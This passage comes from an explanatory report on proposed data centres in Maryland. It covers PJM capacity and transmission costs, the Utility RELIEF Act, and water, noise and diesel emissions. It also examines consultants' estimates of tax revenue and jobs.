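Part of the cost comes from data centers that may never open. PJM buys capacity ahead of time, so it relies on utilities' forecasts of what developers will build. In a letter to PJM's board, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel reported that utilities' latest submissions would raise planned data center growth to about 60 gigawatts by 2030, up from 33 in the previous forecast. For comparison, Maryland's peak demand is about 12 gigawatts.

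A developer may approach several utilities about one project, and each utility may include it in its forecast. In *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked the Public Service Commission to set requirements for the forecasts that Maryland's utilities were due to give PJM on 4 September 2026. David Lapp, the People's Counsel, warned that households could end up paying for new plants and lines "if data centers don't show up".

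Transmission adds a separate cost. A cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia may need new high-voltage lines, some through other states, and PJM divides the cost among utilities across the region. According to a letter in state senator Mike McKay's *Maryland Legislators Urge Utility Leaders to Address Rising Energy Costs*, on his website, customers throughout PJM would pay more than half of one set of costs.

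The People's Counsel took this issue to federal regulators in May 2026. It argued that power lines to serve demand outside the state would add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills and leave the state's customers to cover $2 billion in capital spending, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says*. These figures are an advocate's claims in a dispute, but the rule for dividing the costs does exist, and a Maryland county cannot change it.

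A county moratorium therefore does very little about either cost. The Woodlawn proposal's 150 MW is 0.25% of the 60 GW in the forecasts, and PJM's peak would be the same if the developer built in Virginia instead.

Location matters more when the transmission lines into an area are full, because PJM then sets a separate, higher capacity price there. It did so around Baltimore for 2025–26, when the price reached $466. Under those conditions, another 150 MW of demand in Woodlawn would raise local bills more than the same demand in Ohio. A moratorium can also help by lowering demand forecasts, since a utility has less reason to tell PJM to expect a data center where the county won't allow one.

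### What 150 MW uses in a year

Household bills count the electricity used over time. For a comparison on that basis, suppose the Woodlawn data center ran at an average of 80 percent of its 150 MW:

150 MW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours = 1,051,200 megawatt-hours a year

The average residential customer in Maryland uses 11.2 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the clean-power trade group ACP (2026). Dividing the facility's annual use by that average gives about 94,000 households. A 300 MW campus at Dickerson, run the same way, would use as much electricity as 188,000 households.

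Maryland has little heavy industry. Its whole industrial sector used about 3.6 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2022 (Maryland Department of Natural Resources, 2024), and the Woodlawn data center alone would use 29 percent as much.

### What the Utility RELIEF Act makes developers pay

Governor Wes Moore signed the Utility RELIEF Act on 12 May 2026 as part of an energy package that also included solar subsidies and cuts to energy efficiency spending (Aton, 2026, *Maryland's governor signs energy package, swipes at utilities*). The act lowered the threshold for a "large load customer" from 100 MW to 25 MW, according to Conduit Street's *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Puts Local Approval First* (2026). Customers above the threshold must pay for the upgrades needed to connect them to the grid and must register with the Public Service Commission.

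Under ordinary utility rules, a utility that has to build a substation and a short line for a new data center might recover some of the cost from all its customers through their rates. The act assigns the cost to the data center. In July, Atmosphere offered to spend more than $70 million on a substation at Dickerson, but state law would probably have required much of that spending anyway.

The Woodlawn and Dickerson proposals were both large enough to count under the old threshold. The lower threshold matters for data centers between 25 and 100 MW, which can still need a new substation. A 24 MW data center falls below both the state's threshold and Montgomery County's.

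The act is also meant to address projects that use less power than promised. If a utility builds for 150 MW and the data center uses 60 MW, somebody has to pay for the unneeded equipment. The People's Counsel reads the act as intended to protect households from that cost, and asked for stricter forecasts for the same reason.

The Maryland Governor's Office says the act ensures that data centers "pay for their fair share of energy costs". That reasonably describes how the act treats connections, but it overstates the effect on energy costs as a whole. A Maryland law can't make a Virginia data center pay for a transmission line or change the price in PJM's capacity auction. In News From The States, climate campaigner Dave Arndt warned about the new lines and substation that a very large data center would need. The act addresses much of that concern, but not the rest of the complaint about bills.

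### Where the water figures came from

The Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight told the council in *Bill 4-26* (2026) that a mid-sized data center uses an estimated 300,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 1,000 American households, and that a large one can use up to 500,000.

The analysts took both numbers from news stories and did not measure or calculate either one. They cite an August 2022 NPR story about water scarcity in the industry for the first, and a July 2025 New York Times article about people whose taps ran dry after Meta built a data center nearby for the second. The larger figure comes from reporting about one company's site in another state, and neither figure comes with the data center's size in megawatts or its cooling method.

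Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. With *evaporative cooling*, warm water passes through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Evaporating a gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate roughly 9,500 gallons a day for each megawatt it uses.

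At 80 percent load, the Woodlawn data center would produce about 120 MW of heat and could evaporate more than 1.1 million gallons of water a day, more than twice the analysts' figure for a large data center. With *dry cooling*, water or coolant circulates in a sealed loop and fans blow the heat into the air, so daily water use can be close to zero. But on hot days the system may need compressors, like those in a home air conditioner, so it uses more electricity when the grid has the least spare capacity.

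The same arithmetic helps make sense of the other figures in the two counties' debates:

| Gallons a day | What the figure describes | Heat that much evaporation would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | A Northern Virginia data center, in Baltimore County's study | 2 MW |
| 69,300 | Average for the Dickerson campus, in its developer's plans | 7 MW |
| 300,000 | A "mid-sized" data center, from NPR | 32 MW |
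| 500,000 | A large data center, from The New York Times; also the Dickerson maximum | 53 MW |

The Dickerson campus would have a capacity of at least 300 MW, so the developer's water-use figures can be right only if the design removes most of the heat without evaporating water. A county could check this in the cooling plans, which is a good reason to have developers submit them, as Caroline Taylor proposed.

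The lowest figure comes from *What to know about data centers in Maryland* (Overs, 2026), which also gives the study's figure of 82 gallons of water a day for a county home. That household figure seems too low, since the usual federal estimate is 82 gallons per person and about 300 per household. The Virginia data center uses as much water as 220 homes at 82 gallons each, or 60 homes at 300 gallons each.

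An annual average can also hide peak demand, because evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when rivers may be low and residents are watering their lawns. The analysts were right to connect data centers with drought, but the size of the problem depends on the water's source. A data center that takes river water needs a state withdrawal permit with set limits, as the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Data Centers* explains, while one that buys from a local utility uses water under the utility's permit. In the second case, the county would want to know the data center's peak demand before approving it.

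### Fans and generators

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from cooling equipment. Fans and compressors run day and night, and a large site may have hundreds of them. Backup generators are much louder, but operators run them mainly for tests and power failures.

Good noise measurements are scarce. Public comments published by Frederick County include a complaint from Prince William County, Virginia, that the noise there was "intolerable at 62 decibels". The complaint leaves out who took the reading and from how far away. If the figure is right, the 55-decibel limit in Baltimore County's July draft would allow about a fifth of that sound intensity.

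Even an accurate noise reading can understate the problem, because meters usually give less weight to low-pitched sound, which people hear less well. A steady hum from large fans can therefore keep someone awake while the meter shows a modest number. Montgomery's analysts cited a general paper on environmental noise, not a study of data centers, for their claim that noise harms health. Neither county appears to have published readings from outside its existing data centers, although they would have been inexpensive to take and all four data centers that Montgomery's planners identified are close to homes.

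The evidence on diesel exhaust is better because generators need air permits. The Maryland Department of the Environment (2026) reviewed a Frederick data center with backup engines of 2,750 kilowatts each, along with six of 750 kilowatts and one of 250. The largest engines have a filter that catches soot and a *selective catalytic reduction* system, which uses a chemical and a catalyst to turn smog-forming nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

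A 150 MW data center would need at least 55 generators of that size to run at full load during a power failure. Running them all at full power for 20 hours a year would produce about 3 million kilowatt-hours. Engines that just met the older federal Tier 2 standard could emit around 19 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and similar pollutants. Engines that met Tier 4, the standard in Montgomery's proposed zoning amendment, would emit about 2 tons of nitrogen oxides.

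The benefit would be smaller in practice because the catalyst works only once the exhaust is hot, and many tests are short. State permits limit how long generators can run and at what power, so total emissions depend on the permit as well as the engine. Still, the Frederick permit shows that a developer can install these controls on a real project in Maryland, so a county could reasonably require them.

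Most of the Woodlawn data center's carbon emissions would come from power plants away from the site. PJM's plants emit very roughly a third of a metric ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a year's electricity for the data center would account for about 350,000 metric tons. A moratorium would keep the diesel exhaust out of Woodlawn, but if the developer built elsewhere in PJM, the power plants would still emit about as much carbon dioxide.

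### The $20 million estimate

The most detailed revenue estimate in the Maryland debate is in the Maryland Tech Council's *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025), by the consultants Sage Policy Group. It estimates that Prince George's County would collect $19.9 million a year from an 800,000-square-foot, 300 MW data center. Of this, $11.8 million would come from taxes on equipment, $8 million from taxes on the land and building, and about $100,000 from income tax.

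The Maryland Tech Council commissioned the work with three union locals, according to its *New Study*. The unions represent electricians, steamfitters and plumbers, who would help build data centers. This is a reason to check the estimate's assumptions, but not to reject the estimate.

Sage estimated the property tax on the building at $8 million by applying the county's rate of $1 per $100 to an assumed assessed value of $800 million. The equipment tax estimate is less certain. Sage did not give a value for the servers, but its tax rates and revenues imply about $475 million, or $1.6 million per megawatt. Current AI chips can cost many times that, so the first year's tax could be much higher. But computers lose taxable value quickly, and the estimate leaves out a tax credit that the county could grant. If the county waived the equipment tax completely, its revenue would fall to about $8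 million.

One of Sage's figures for state revenue looks wrong. Sage expected $9.5 million a year from a charge of $0.00062 per kilowatt-hour, but a 300 MW data center running at full capacity all year would owe only $1.6 million. Sage may have included sales tax on electricity without explaining it. The possible error doesn't affect the county's $19.9 million.

Sage's estimate is 36 times the actual receipts that the Howard County Council reported for tax year 2025, which were $552,176 from one existing data center. The gap doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because Sage was estimating the revenue from a new hyperscale data center at full size. The council's analysts also did not give the existing center's size or separate taxes on its equipment from taxes on its building.

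Other places give a fuller picture:

| Place | Revenue | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Howard County | $552,176 in 2025 | Collected from one data center |
| Prince George's County | $19.9 million a year | Sage's estimate for 300 MW |
| Frederick County | Over $50 million by November 2025 | Collected in recordation tax on one campus |
| Frederick County | $68.8 million a year | The county's forecast of real property tax from the same campus |
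| Loudoun County, Virginia | $875 million in fiscal 2024 | Collected from all its data centers |

Frederick's county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, gave the Frederick and Loudoun figures in testimony to a state Senate committee in February 2026. Recordation tax is due when someone records a deed or mortgage, so the $50 million is not annual income. The $68.8 million is a forecast based on early talks with state assessors.

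More than three-quarters of Loudoun's revenue came from computer equipment. State law doesn't let Frederick tax data center equipment, so Fitzwater was asking for that power. The bill she supported, SB 427, would have let each county set a special rate for the equipment, as Conduit Street's *MACo Welcomes Fair, Flexible Tax Authority for Data Centers* (2026) explains. Baltimore and Montgomery counties already tax business equipment, so Prince George's is a better comparison for them than Frederick.

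Sage's estimate is for a data center the size of the one Atmosphere planned at Dickerson. If Montgomery collected the same amount, six years of payments would cover about 14 percent of the $854 million that the county expected to lose over that time. For Woodlawn, at half the megawatts, the same method gives an estimate of about $10 million a year.

The state also gives up revenue through its 2020 sales tax exemption for data center equipment. At Maryland's 6 percent rate, the tax on even $475 million of servers would be more than $28 million, and the owner would owe part of that again whenever it replaced servers. Moore announced in September that he would work with the legislature to repeal the exemption (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). Repeal would bring in money from each data center but might lead some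 developers to choose Virginia.

A data center's host county keeps the property tax while the whole region shares the capacity costs, so each county has a financial reason to approve data centers even if the region would be better off with fewer. In Taylor's hypothetical, ratepayers lose $20 and the county gains $10 in tax. Whether that trade is worthwhile has no simple answer, because most of those ratepayers live outside the county.

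### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Sage estimated that building the 300 MW data center would support 4,807 jobs. About 3,365 of them would be in construction, and the rest would come from suppliers and workers spending their wages.

A "job" here means one position for one year, so a person who worked on the site for two years would count as two jobs. Construction would take a little more than two years, so on average no more than about 1,700 people would be working on the site at a time. Half of that is 850, close to the "loose guess" of 1,000 that union leader Mike McHale gave for the 150 MW project in Woodlawn.

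Once construction ended, the data center would employ about 100 people at nearly $100,000 a year, including benefits. Sage got the job figure by assuming one employee for every 8,000 square feet. Only about a third of jobs in Prince George's County go to county residents, so perhaps 34 of the 100 workers would live there. Sage estimated that the data center would support another 209 jobs elsewhere in the Maryland economy, for a total of 309.

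Three months earlier, *Data Centers Can Accelerate Maryland's Job Growth and Bridge State's Budget Gap*, from the same trade group, the Maryland Tech Council, had promoted a higher number, nearly 500 permanent jobs for a data center of the same floor area. Both totals come from economic models, and a different assumption about staffing or local suppliers can easily produce a difference that large.

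Virginia's much larger job totals call for the same caution. According to the Northern Virginia Technology Council's *New NVTC Report* (2026), data centers supported more than 112,000 jobs in the state in 2025. The industry group's figure measures total economic impact, so a Maryland county can't use it to predict how many people a finished data center would employ.

The best check would be a count of employees at data centers already operating in Maryland. Nature Forward, a conservation group, tried to get one but had trouble obtaining job data from the state, it reported in *Data Centers are said to create jobs, but people need to know*. HB 270 called for an evaluation of both construction and operating jobs, so the overdue state report may provide those numbers.
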